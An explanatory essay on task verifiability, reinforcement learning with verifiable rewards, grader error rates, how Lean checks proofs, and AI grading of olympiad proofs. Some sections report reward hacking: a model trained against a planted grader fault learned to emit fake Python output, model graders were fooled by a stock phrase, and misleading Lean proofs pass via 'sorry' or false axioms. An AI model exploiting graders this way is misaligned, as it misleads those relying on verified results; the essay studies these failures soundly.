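# Verifiable and non-verifiable tasks in AI: why formal proofs are easy to check, and what translation into Lean changes

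## What makes a task verifiable

A task is verifiable if a fixed procedure can mark its outputs right or wrong with little effort and few errors. One example is solving an equation whose answer is already known. A task is non-verifiable if people can assess its outputs only by judgement, because there is no agreed procedure for deciding whether they are good. Examples include writing a eulogy and giving career advice. Many tasks fall somewhere in between, since procedures vary in how much effort they take and how accurate they are.

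The distinction between verifiable and non-verifiable tasks affects how developers build language models. Much of a model's training consists of scoring its attempts at tasks. The grader, meaning whatever does the scoring, can be a person, another model or a program, and a program can score far more attempts than experts could read. The distinction also affects users. If checking an answer takes as long as producing one, the user saves little time by asking for it, and if nobody can check it, the user has to take it on trust.

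### Checking and doing

Someone solving a sudoku may try and abandon dozens of digits, but checking the finished grid only requires confirming that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once.

Factorization is also hard to do but easy to check. In October 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented the two factors of the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1 to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. According to ProofWiki's *Composite Mersenne Number/Examples/M67*, he worked out the number longhand on one part of the blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on another, and sat down without a word when the results matched. Anyone with a pencil can repeat that multiplication, but finding the factors reportedly took Cole "three years of Sundays". The writer E. T. Bell reported that phrase, and historians tend to distrust his stories,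 according to *Hunting Prime Numbers*.

Other tasks are no easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives several examples in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every factual claim in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. A scientific hypothesis can take far longer to test than to propose. Anyone can propose in five seconds that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years.

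Preparation can make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases lets a grader check a program by running it instead of reading its code. Someone still has to solve the problem or write the tests beforehand, but the same key or tests can then be used to check any number of attempts. Open research questions have no answer key, so this approach isn't available for the problems where people would most like to use it.

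### Wei's five properties and the verifier's law

Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training: objective truth (everyone agrees what a good solution is), fast checking (a check takes a few seconds), scalable checking (many checks can run at once), low noise (the verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality), and continuous reward (the check scores solutions by degree, so a near miss scores above a hopeless attempt). Sudoku, when marked simply right or wrong, has only the first four. The bison diet fails at least the speed requirement.

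From this he derives the "verifier's law": the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the better ones. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. This problem has all five properties. The size of the outer hexagon can be measured for every valid arrangement, so even a slightly smaller one counts as progress.

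The law is a rule of thumb, because nobody has a scale of verifiability for testing whether the relationship is "proportional". Wei's broader evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that these are easy to check. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Since the benchmarks consist almost entirely of checkable tasks, we can't learn much from them about how well AI does on other tasks. The law is plausible because of a particular training method, and we can also see from that method where the law stops applying.

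### Training on checked answers

*Tulu 3* (2024), the published training recipe for an open family of language models, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program checks the output and the result determines the reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of a common version of this training into four steps.

1. Sampling. The model receives a problem and writes several independent answers, say eight.
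2. Scoring. A program gives each answer 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. Suppose two of the eight pass.
3. Comparison. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The average here is 0.25 and the deviation about 0.43, so the two passing answers get a value of about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58.
4. Update. A small adjustment to the model's internal weights makes answers with positive values more probable and answers with negative values less so.

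The round then repeats many thousands of times with other problems, and no person reads the answers. The reward applies to the whole answer, including any bad reasoning that happened to end in the right number.

The original recipe used about 30,000 prompts: school word problems, competition mathematics, and instructions where a program can test whether the model complied. It gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and deducted points as the model drifted from its starting point. Its update rule differed from the one above in how it estimated the average. The smaller of the two reported models, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 84.3 to 87.6 on the word problems and from 42.0 to 43.7 on the competition set, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. When a model drifted too far from its starting point, its average usually fell.

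Suppose the factoring task uses a number made by multiplying two secret 300-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly, and the task has Wei's first four properties. It lacks the fifth, because checking a wrong factor doesn't show how wrong it is. A model that guesses will in practice never be right, so all eight answers score 0, the same as their average, and the update has nothing to reinforce. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical analysis, if the chance of a right answer starts at zero, it stays there. A model could learn to carry out a known factoring method, but no known method can factor numbers of this size in reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

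Wei could reply that the law covers only tasks that are possible to solve. That is fair, but the exemption matters a lot, since nobody knows in advance whether an unsolved problem can be solved. Easy checking makes training possible when a model already produces right answers occasionally, or when partial success receives partial credit.

### Kinds of check, from strict to loose

The most useful way to compare graders is by how often they approve wrong outputs, an error called false acceptance. The opposite error is rejecting a correct output.

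A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program can check every step. The best-known tool for this is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) class proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, meaning graders that never accept a wrong answer. Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors.

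Comparison with a known answer ranks next, below formal proof, because it checks only the final line and because both answer keys and checking programs contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report one checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or larger. The more typical mistake is to reject a correct answer, because a crude program treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, one such checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model marking the same set accepted 33.6% of wrong answers.

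Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they miss errors on any other input. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise; an extended version has about 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two other collections of programming tasks, where the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

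A rubric is a written list of criteria, each scored separately, for grading an open-ended answer. A language model usually does the scoring, so a grade can be wrong because the criteria are bad or because the model misjudges the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe attacks in which model graders approved a single symbol or a stock opening phrase with no solution. These attacks raised the average false-acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, both 2024 models.

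Human preference is the loosest of the five. People pick the better of two outputs, and developers train a second model to predict these choices and use its predictions as the reward. Because people pick the answer they like, a fluent but false one can win. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, presents program-checked rewards as a way to avoid the subjectivity and expense of collecting preferences. When the *Tulu 3* team added predicted preferences to program-checked rewards, the results became noisier.

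The ranking is rough. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on exactly what it tests and who built it than on the family it belongs to. For instance, tests written by a language model often rejected correct programs.

### The cost of false acceptances

When right answers are rare, a grader with a small false-acceptance rate can still pass more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 10,000 times and 1% of the attempts are right. The grader passes 90% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones. It therefore passes 90 of the 100 right attempts and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about 85% of the 585 attempts it passes are wrong.

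In general, let b be the share of attempts that are right, t the share of right attempts that pass, and f the false-acceptance rate. Then

share of passed answers that are wrong = (1 − b) × f / [b × t + (1 − b) × f]

Keeping b at 1% and t at 90%, and lowering only f, gives the following.

| False-acceptance rate | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
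| 5% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 1 | 1% |
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0% |

Getting the grader to pass more of the right attempts barely helps. If it passed every right attempt but still passed 5% of the wrong ones, 83% of the passes would be wrong. Harder problems also need stricter graders. When one attempt in a thousand is right, a false-acceptance rate of 0.1% leaves about 53% of the passes wrong, compared with 10% when one in a hundred is right.

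Retrying does not make an accepted answer more likely to be right either. A user who keeps sampling until something passes will eventually get an accepted answer, but in the first example that answer is right only 15% of the time, however many attempts it took. Stroebl and colleagues found this limit in practice when they let models of varying strength write programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran the accepted programs through a far more thorough set. Some weaker models could not match a stronger model's single attempt even with unlimited retries. When the researchers applied a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for some weak models it was zero.

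They also found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, which sounds like the opposite. The formula shows how both can be true. A stronger model may double f to 10% because its mistakes are subtler, but if it is right half the time, only 10% of its accepted outputs are wrong. This supports the advice in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* to measure the grader's error rates again whenever the model changes.

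#### Errors during training

Training turns out to be more forgiving than the calculation suggests, up to a point. The comparison step rewards an answer relative to its group, so what counts is whether right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Rad and colleagues sum this up in one number, J = t − f. In the example J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and learning can proceed even though most of the passes are wrong. In their simplified model the share p of wrong answers changes over time as

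dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the size of the updates and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if it is negative, they take over. The equation also implies a slow start. With the grader above, p falls about 300 times more slowly when 1% of answers are right than when half are.

Other work supports the optimistic reading when errors are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model training on MBPP stayed within about one percentage point of the error-free result at a 20% noise rate, and within about two points at 30%. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that a developer who knows both error rates can correct for them. In the running example, a pass would count as 1.12 and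 a failure as −0.06, so the average would be exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

Real graders seldom err at random, though. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how such systematic errors affect training by planting faults in an otherwise perfect grader of decimal arithmetic. In one run, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code and then invent its output: asked for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637, it produced −33.054. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound grader. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers politely but usually still did the arithmetic properly, and its accuracy levelled off below the normal result. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome,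 since even a fault that the model rarely triggered at first could end in collapse.

It is less clear how often this happens with graders used in practice. Zhang trained small models against MBPP's original tests and against the extended ones, and after 400 steps the difference on fresh problems was 0.2 percentage points. Yet an audit of one model's 2,821 answers that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones found real errors in about 48%. The models made the same mistakes before training, which suggests that the original tests rewarded existing errors without teaching the models to seek out new ones. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the runs were short, so the result is only weak evidence that larger models would behave the same way. Together with the planted faults, it supports Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion that whether a model can find and repeat an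 error matters more than how common the error is.

### Is checking easier in general?

All of this assumes that an easy and accurate check exists. John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), has argued that the intuition that checking is easier than doing comes from a biased sample. This intuition leads many people who work on AI to suppose that such a check usually exists.

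Wentworth starts with the class of problems that computer scientists call NP, which are roughly the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe that many of them are much harder to solve than to check. But examples drawn from NP are selected for being easy to check. Wentworth says they therefore support only the claim that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy, which is much weaker than the claim that checking is easier in general.

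He offers a counterexample from outside the class. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, since one that prints a word and ends will do, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it eventually stops.

One reply to Wentworth was that the example proves little about delegating work. If the job is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who orders a program that stops can refuse any program that doesn't obviously stop. Everyday experience supports this reply, since reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it.

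Someone in the same discussion replied that the difficulty arises mainly when there is an adversary, possibly an implicit one. A checker who must handle every possible input must also handle inputs chosen to fool them. Sending back doubtful work is then a weak defence, because deceptive work is designed to look sound. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch everything.

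This seems the better account of where the trouble lies, and the arithmetic experiment shows why it needs the word "implicit". Repeated updates in favour of whatever passed were enough for the fault to be found and exploited, though nobody wanted to deceive the grader. Still, the optimists have a point about flaws that someone has already found. Searching a large program for a security hole is hard, but confirming one that another person or model has pointed out is often quick. Showing that the program has no holes at all remains hard.

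A task can also be made easier to check by requiring the supplier to provide an argument along with the result. The checker can then reject any result whose argument is missing or too hard to follow. No general method can determine whether a given program computes a given function, but if the supplier provides a proof in a formal language that it does, a checking program can determine whether the proof is valid by going through it one step at a time.

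## How Lean checks a short theorem

A theorem from school arithmetic is enough to show how Lean checks a proof: the sum of two even numbers is even.

### The proof in prose and in Lean

A number is even if it is twice some whole number. A prose proof, meaning one in ordinary language and notation for human readers, might go like this:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n. So a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number. Hence a + b is even.

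Most readers accept this proof at a glance, partly because they fill in the gaps. For instance, it includes no reason why 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). A Lean proof needs a reason for that step. The Lean version below comes from *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of the official Lean tutorial, with some letters changed to match the prose.

```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ c, a = 2 * c

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) :
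    IsEven (a + b) :=
  match h1, h2 with
  | ⟨m, hm⟩, ⟨n, hn⟩ =>
    ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines "even". `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `a : Nat` means that a is one of them. The sign `:=` separates a name from its meaning, `∃` means "there exists", and `*` is multiplication. The whole line means that a is even if there is a number c such that a equals 2 times c.

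The next two lines state the theorem and name it `even_plus_even` so that later proofs can cite it. The brackets contain what is given: two natural numbers a and b, a proof `h1` that a is even, and a proof `h2` that b is even. The claim, `IsEven (a + b)`, comes after the colon, and everything after the `:=` is the proof.

The line beginning with `match` splits the two given proofs into their components. A proof that a is even has two components, a number and a proof that a is twice that number. The next line names them `m` and `hm`, so `hm` is a proof that a = 2 * m. It also names the components of the proof for b `n` and `hn`. These two lines correspond to the sentence beginning "Then a = 2m" in the prose proof.

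The last line builds a proof that a + b is even, again out of two components. The number is m + n. The other component has to be a proof that a + b = 2 * (m + n), and the word `by` introduces instructions for constructing it. The instruction `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces one expression with an equal one. It changes the equation three times:

| Fact used | Equation after the rewrite |
|---|---|
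| (start) | a + b = 2 * (m + n) |
| `hm` | 2 * m + b = 2 * (m + n) |
| `hn` | 2 * m + 2 * n = 2 * (m + n) |
| `Nat.mul_add` | 2 * m + 2 * n = 2 * m + 2 * n |

`Nat.mul_add`, a theorem in Lean's basic library, states that x * (y + z) = x * y + x * z for all natural numbers x, y and z. It supplies the reason missing from the prose. Both sides of the equation are now identical, so the proof is finished, because everything equals itself.

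### Statements as types

Programming languages sort values into types. The value 3 is a natural number and "cat" is a piece of text. A function that doubles natural numbers has the type `Nat → Nat`, because it takes a natural number and returns one. Type checking confirms that every function receives input of the right type. A program that applies the doubling function to "cat" fails the check before anyone runs it.

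Lean can use the same kind of check for proofs because of the Curry–Howard correspondence. A statement is a type, a proof is a term (an expression) of that type, and checking the proof means type checking the term. The lecture notes *A general introduction to type theory* attribute the idea to Church, Curry, Howard and de Bruijn.

For example, `IsEven 6` is a type, and one of its terms is the number 3 paired with a proof that 6 = 2 * 3. `IsEven 7` is also a type, but it has no terms, because no natural number doubled gives 7. A false statement can thus be valid Lean, but it can't be proved. *Did you prove it?*, a Lean community checklist for people who think they have proved something, warns that you can easily define the statement 2 + 2 = 5 and name it without proving it.

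The correspondence covers the words that hold mathematical arguments together.

| Statement | What a proof of it is |
|---|---|
| A and B | a pair: a proof of A and a proof of B |
| if A, then B | a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| every x has property P | a function that takes any x and returns a proof that x has P |
| some x has property P | a pair: a particular x and a proof that it has P |

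By this table, `even_plus_even` is a function that takes two numbers and, for each, a proof that it is even, and returns a proof that their sum is even. Given 6 and 4, with 3 and 2 as their halves, it returns a pair containing the number 5 and a proof that 6 + 4 = 2 * 5.

This also explains how a finite check can cover infinitely many cases. Lean checks that the function's output has the declared type whatever the inputs are, without trying any even numbers. In the same way, a programmer can know that a doubling function returns a number without running it on every number.

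### From the text to the kernel

The *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of Lean's reference manual describes how Lean translates the text a person writes into the form it checks. The front end's parser first turns the characters into a tree that shows which parts belong together. Its elaborator then translates the tree into a much simpler core language and fills in whatever the writer left out. The finished term goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects it.

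The front end fills in many details that the user leaves out. The definition of `IsEven` doesn't specify what kind of number 2 is, so the elaborator infers from `a : Nat` that 2 is a natural number and that `*` is multiplication of natural numbers. The core language makes these details explicit. In the tutorial's printout of one proof, 0 becomes `@OfNat.ofNat Nat (nat_lit 0) (instOfNatNat (nat_lit 0))`. The elaborator also carries out instructions such as `rw`, called tactics, and turns each into a term.

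Some of this work involves guessing. Suppose someone has shown that g(0, 0) = 0 and gives 0 as an example of a number x with some unstated property. The property might be g(x, x) = x, g(x, x) = 0, or g(x, 0) = x, and the elaborator has to choose from context. No procedure can solve every problem of this kind, so Lean uses approximate methods, and a correct argument sometimes fails because the elaborator couldn't infer the intended meaning.

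The kernel has no guessing to do. Much simplified, the term for the even-numbers theorem looks like this:

```lean
fun a b h1 h2 =>
  Exists.elim h1 (fun m hm =>
    Exists.elim h2 (fun n hn =>
      Exists.intro (m + n) equation))
```

Here `fun` introduces a function and its inputs, `Exists.elim` takes apart a proof that something exists, `Exists.intro` builds one, and `equation` stands for the term that `rw` produced. The check then comes down to these steps:

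1. The claim is that some c satisfies a + b = 2 * c. The term offers m + n as c, so `equation` must have the type a + b = 2 * (m + n).
2. Inside `equation`, `hm` has the type a = 2 * m and `hn` has the type b = 2 * n. Substituting both into a + b gives 2 * m + 2 * n.
3. `Nat.mul_add` is also a function. With the inputs 2, m and n, its output has the type 2 * (m + n) = 2 * m + 2 * n. The two sides therefore agree, and `equation` has the required type.
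4. The whole term now has the type "some c satisfies a + b = 2 * c". The kernel replaces `IsEven (a + b)` with its definition, finds the same expression, and accepts.

If the author had typed `m * n` instead of `m + n`, the goal would be `a + b = 2 * (m * n)`. After the first two rewrites, `Nat.mul_add` would have nothing to act on, and the front end would report an error. If `rw` had a bug and produced a term anyway, that term would have the wrong type and the kernel would reject it. Since every tactic has to produce a term for the kernel, Lean's developers conclude that bugs in tactics don't threaten the system's soundness.

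The same reasoning applies to whoever wrote the proof. In the talk *Verified Collaboration*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2025), told his audience that they didn't need to trust him or his automation to use his proofs. Likewise, the kernel checks a language model's proof the same way however the model produced it. People do have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough that, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a dedicated amateur could write a replacement, and several independent checkers already exist.

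### Checking a proof and searching for one

The kernel checks a finished term by applying a fixed list of rules to each part of it. Someone looking for a proof has no term to start from. The even-numbers theorem needed only one idea, using m + n as the number, and the prose proof already supplies it. In harder theorems, finding the right object or intermediate result can take years. Adam Marblestone, who is on the board of the organization that develops Lean, explains in the magazine Asterisk that a proof assistant checks a proof someone has written, while an automated prover would have to come up with the proof.

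In principle, a program could search for a proof by brute force, submitting every possible text to Lean in order of length. The last line of the even-numbers proof has 36 characters. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10^61 texts of that length, so nobody could run such a search even for this theorem. Practical searches depend on good guesses about what to try next, from a mathematician, a tactic or a trained model.

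The search may also never end. Brute force would eventually find a proof if the statement has one, but would run forever if it has none. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of basic logic, whether it has a proof, and the same is true of Lean's richer logic. So there is no general way to calculate, from a statement, a length beyond which a program can stop looking for a proof. If there were, the program could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every text up to that length.

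A failed search therefore doesn't show whether the statement is true. The proof may be longer than anything tried so far, the statement may be false, or the axioms may be unable to prove or disprove it. For example, the Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The programming tutorial Learn X in Y Minutes states the conjecture in a few lines of Lean but doesn't prove it. Mathematicians have tried and failed to prove it for decades, but those failures don't disprove it. To show that a statement is false, someone has to prove its negation, and the kernel can check that proof like any other.

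#### What makes checking slow

Checking can still take a long time. The kernel has to go through the whole term, which may be enormous, and even a short term can require a long calculation. For example, Lean accepts `rfl`, meaning "both sides are the same", as a complete proof of 2 + 3 = 5, because the kernel computes both sides and compares them. For other statements, checking `rfl` can take millions of steps. The way a function is defined also matters, since some kinds of repeated calculation run much more slowly in the kernel than others.

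Authors can avoid the wait by using Lean's compiler, which turns the calculation into fast machine code. The manual's example is the sum of the numbers from 0 to 1,000, which is 500,500. But the proof then depends on the whole compiler being correct, and the compiler is far larger than the kernel.

*A general introduction to type theory* presents the Curry–Howard idea as making it decidable whether something is a proof, meaning that a procedure always gives an answer. This is slightly too strong for Lean, whose developers acknowledge in the manual that someone can construct a term on which the kernel never stops, although they know of no case outside code written for that purpose. Soundness is unaffected, because a check that never ends never accepts anything. However, a user can't tell whether a long check is endless or merely slow.

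### Mathlib, the standard axioms and "sorry"

Most people who write Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. According to de Moura, it had over 500 contributors and 1.8 million lines of code by May 2025. Mathlib has its own definition of an even number, `Even`, and its own proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, so users can cite that theorem in a few characters. Additions to the library can shorten later proofs, and Marblestone cites its growth as one reason formalization is becoming faster for mathematicians.

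A proof that cites other theorems is only as good as what they rest on, and at the bottom are axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's *Axioms* lists three that are part of how people do ordinary mathematics in the system:

- `propext`: if two statements each imply the other, they are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a mathematician groups objects together and treats each group as a single object, related members give the same object. For example, 1/2 and 2/4 give the same fraction.
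- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one member, there is a way to pick one. Lean uses this to derive the rule that every statement is either true or false.

Anyone can add more axioms, and Lean can't check whether they are true. In a two-line example from the manual, the first line declares a false statement as an axiom, and the second uses it to prove that 2 = 5.

```lean
axiom false_is_true : False
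theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

People more often leave a gap by writing the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should go, so that they can work on the rest first. Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. The placeholder uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, including 2 = 5.

The warning appears where the placeholder is, and this may be far from the theorem that a reader cares about. Suppose the author of the even-numbers proof had used their own lemma, called `distribute`, instead of `Nat.mul_add`:

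```lean
theorem distribute (x y z : Nat) : x * (y + z) = x * y + x * z := sorry
```

Lean's editor would show a warning at `distribute`, but it would still put its blue double check mark beside `even_plus_even`, whose own proof has no gap. To find the hole, the reader adds one line after the theorem:

```lean
#print axioms even_plus_even
```

This command lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, including those inherited from other theorems. Here the list would contain `sorryAx`. For a finished proof, it should contain no axioms beyond the three standard ones. In a collection of examples by Colboubrani (2025), the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 depends on no axioms. If a proof relies on the compiler for a calculation, the list also includes an extra axiom for that.

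The list is enough when the author is honest but may have made mistakes. It offers less protection against an author who is trying to mislead the reader, because Lean lets users extend the system, and a file can use such extensions to change how Lean interprets a statement. In their guide to validating proofs, Lean's developers group unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. They recommend that the reader write the statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the supplied proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that statement.

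### What a person still has to read

All of these checks leave open whether the formal statement, meaning the theorem as written in Lean, is the one its author intended. Suppose someone changes one digit in the definition of `IsEven`:

```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ c, a = 3 * c
```

The rest of the file can stay the same. The theorem is still named `even_plus_even`, its statement still ends in `IsEven (a + b)`, and the proof still works because `Nat.mul_add` holds for 3 as well as for 2. The kernel accepts it, and the list of axioms contains nothing unusual. But the theorem now establishes that the sum of two multiples of 3 is a multiple of 3. By this definition, 9 is "even" and 4 isn't. The kernel has made no error, since the proof is valid for the formal statement. The name `IsEven` is misleading, but names have no effect on the check.

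A typing error like this is easy to spot. The next definition looks more reasonable, since an even number is one whose half is a whole number:

```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ c, a / 2 = c

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  ⟨(a + b) / 2, rfl⟩
```

In Lean, dividing one natural number by another rounds down, so 7 / 2 is 3. Every natural number therefore counts as "even", and the theorem is trivially true. One clue is that the proof never uses `h1` or `h2`, the assumptions that a and b are even. Someone who reads only the statement would miss that clue and would need to know how Lean's division works to notice the problem.

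One way to test a definition is to prove small facts about it. A sound definition of "even" should allow proofs that 4 is even and that 7 is not. The first wrong definition fails on 4, and the second fails on 7. A stronger test is to define the idea in two ways and prove that the definitions agree. The tutorial *Inductively Defined Propositions* does this for even numbers, using a step-by-step test for evenness as one definition and "twice some number" as the other. Lean can check these proofs, but a person has to decide which facts a good definition should satisfy.

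For the even-numbers theorem, the reader needs to read only a definition and a statement, three lines in all, and can skip the proof. In research mathematics the statement may also be short, but its definitions depend on other definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means. The Lean community's checklist gives the example of someone who proves a complicated statement named `TheRiemannHypothesis` that isn't the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib reduces this risk for some famous problems, because its maintainers have checked its formal statements of the Riemann Hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem. People do sometimes get formal statements wrong, and when Mathlib has no statement of a claimed theorem, the checklist requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal version matches the claim.

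## Proofs in prose: olympiad solutions and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians still write nearly all their proofs in prose, and human readers check them as the kernel checks a formal proof. If two mathematicians disagree about a step, they can add detail until one of them sees the mistake, and they almost always end up agreeing. In Wei's terms, prose proofs have objective truth but lack fast checking and low noise.

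### One bad step in 500

Suppose a proof has 500 steps and its author gets each one right with probability 99.9%. If the errors are independent of each other, the probability that the whole proof is right is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

An author who makes one mistake per thousand steps therefore writes a flawed proof about 39% of the time at this length. For n steps and a small error rate ε, the probability of a flawless proof is about e^(−nε), where nε is the average number of errors per proof, here one half.

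| Steps in the proof | Flawless, at 99.9% per step | Flawless, at 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% |

Real errors are not independent. An author who gets a sign wrong in a definition will carry the mistake into every formula that uses the definition. If errors always came in groups of five, an average of half an error per proof would mean one group in every ten proofs, and about 90% of proofs would contain no error. Steps also differ in difficulty, and the calculation treats a misprint and a fatal gap alike, although authors can repair most mistakes. So 61% is not an estimate for any actual proof. Length still affects real proofs, though, and an error rate that hardly matters in a one-page proof can make a flaw likely in a hundred-page one.

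A reader can reject the proof after finding one bad step, but has to check all 500 steps to accept it, and nothing shows which step is bad. Suppose a reader notices a real error 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A proof that passes this reader is flawless about 90% of the time, up from 61%. A second, equally careful reader who misses different errors would raise the figure to 98%. In practice, readers tend to miss the same errors, because errors that survive one careful reading look plausible.

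Readers used to save effort by judging the writing. Fluent prose and correct terminology were some evidence that the author knew the subject, so an editor could quickly dismiss a clumsy manuscript and skim the routine parts of a fluent one. The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that this no longer works, since a language model writes equally polished prose whether or not the argument holds. Its mistakes can also appear where a competent human author would never make one, so a reader can't safely skim any part of its proof.

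### How well models grade olympiad proofs

If reading proofs is the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to have models read them. Mathematical olympiads are a good place to test this because solutions run to a few pages at most, the organizers publish their own, and markers follow a scheme that awards up to 7 points per problem.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave language models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, too soon for any solutions to have entered the training data. Each model attempted each problem four times, and two experts independently marked every solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, earning about 25% of the points. All the others earned less than 5%, although several did very well in competitions that ask only for a numerical answer. The researchers then asked two models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to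 mark the same solutions, and gave them a correct solution and the marking scheme. Both gave points for wrong or unjustified reasoning, inflating the scores by a factor of up to 20. A factor that large was possible only because the true scores were so close to zero, but the inflated marks still made failed attempts look respectable.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a larger study from that summer, had more encouraging results. It collected human verdicts on more than 5,000 proofs by language models, including solutions to problems from the USA and international olympiads. The judges accepted 43% of the proofs, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a survey of AI in mathematical research. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged proofs, it gave the right verdict on 85.4% of them, compared with 90.4% for human judges. Models were markedly worse at judging proofs they had written themselves.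 *The Open Proof Corpus* also reports that a small model of 8 billion parameters, trained on its data, judged proofs as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. A verdict of right or wrong is easier to give than a mark out of 7, the graders were newer, and the corpus contained a fair share of correct proofs. The last difference matters because a grader's rate of false acceptances depends on how many of the proofs are correct. Suppose a grader is right 85.4% of the time on correct and incorrect proofs alike. If 43% of the proofs are correct, about 18% of the ones it accepts are wrong. That figure rises to about 76% if only 5% are correct, as on a contest too hard for the solver.

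Grading olympiad solutions is a harder test. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of benchmarks named after the International Mathematical Olympiad. In one of them, a model has to grade a solution given only the problem and the solution itself. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached the gold standard at the olympiad matched the human grade only 50.2% of the time, with an average error of 18.4%, or about 1.3 points out of 7. An automatic grader from the same project produced scores that agreed closely with human ones, but it received a reference solution and grading guidelines, and the researchers compared its totals over 30 problems, where random errors largely cancel. If single marks are off by 1.3 points on average, in no consistent direction, the average of 30 marks is off by only about a quarter of a point. That is accurate enough to rank two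 models, but averaging doesn't help determine whether one particular proof is right.

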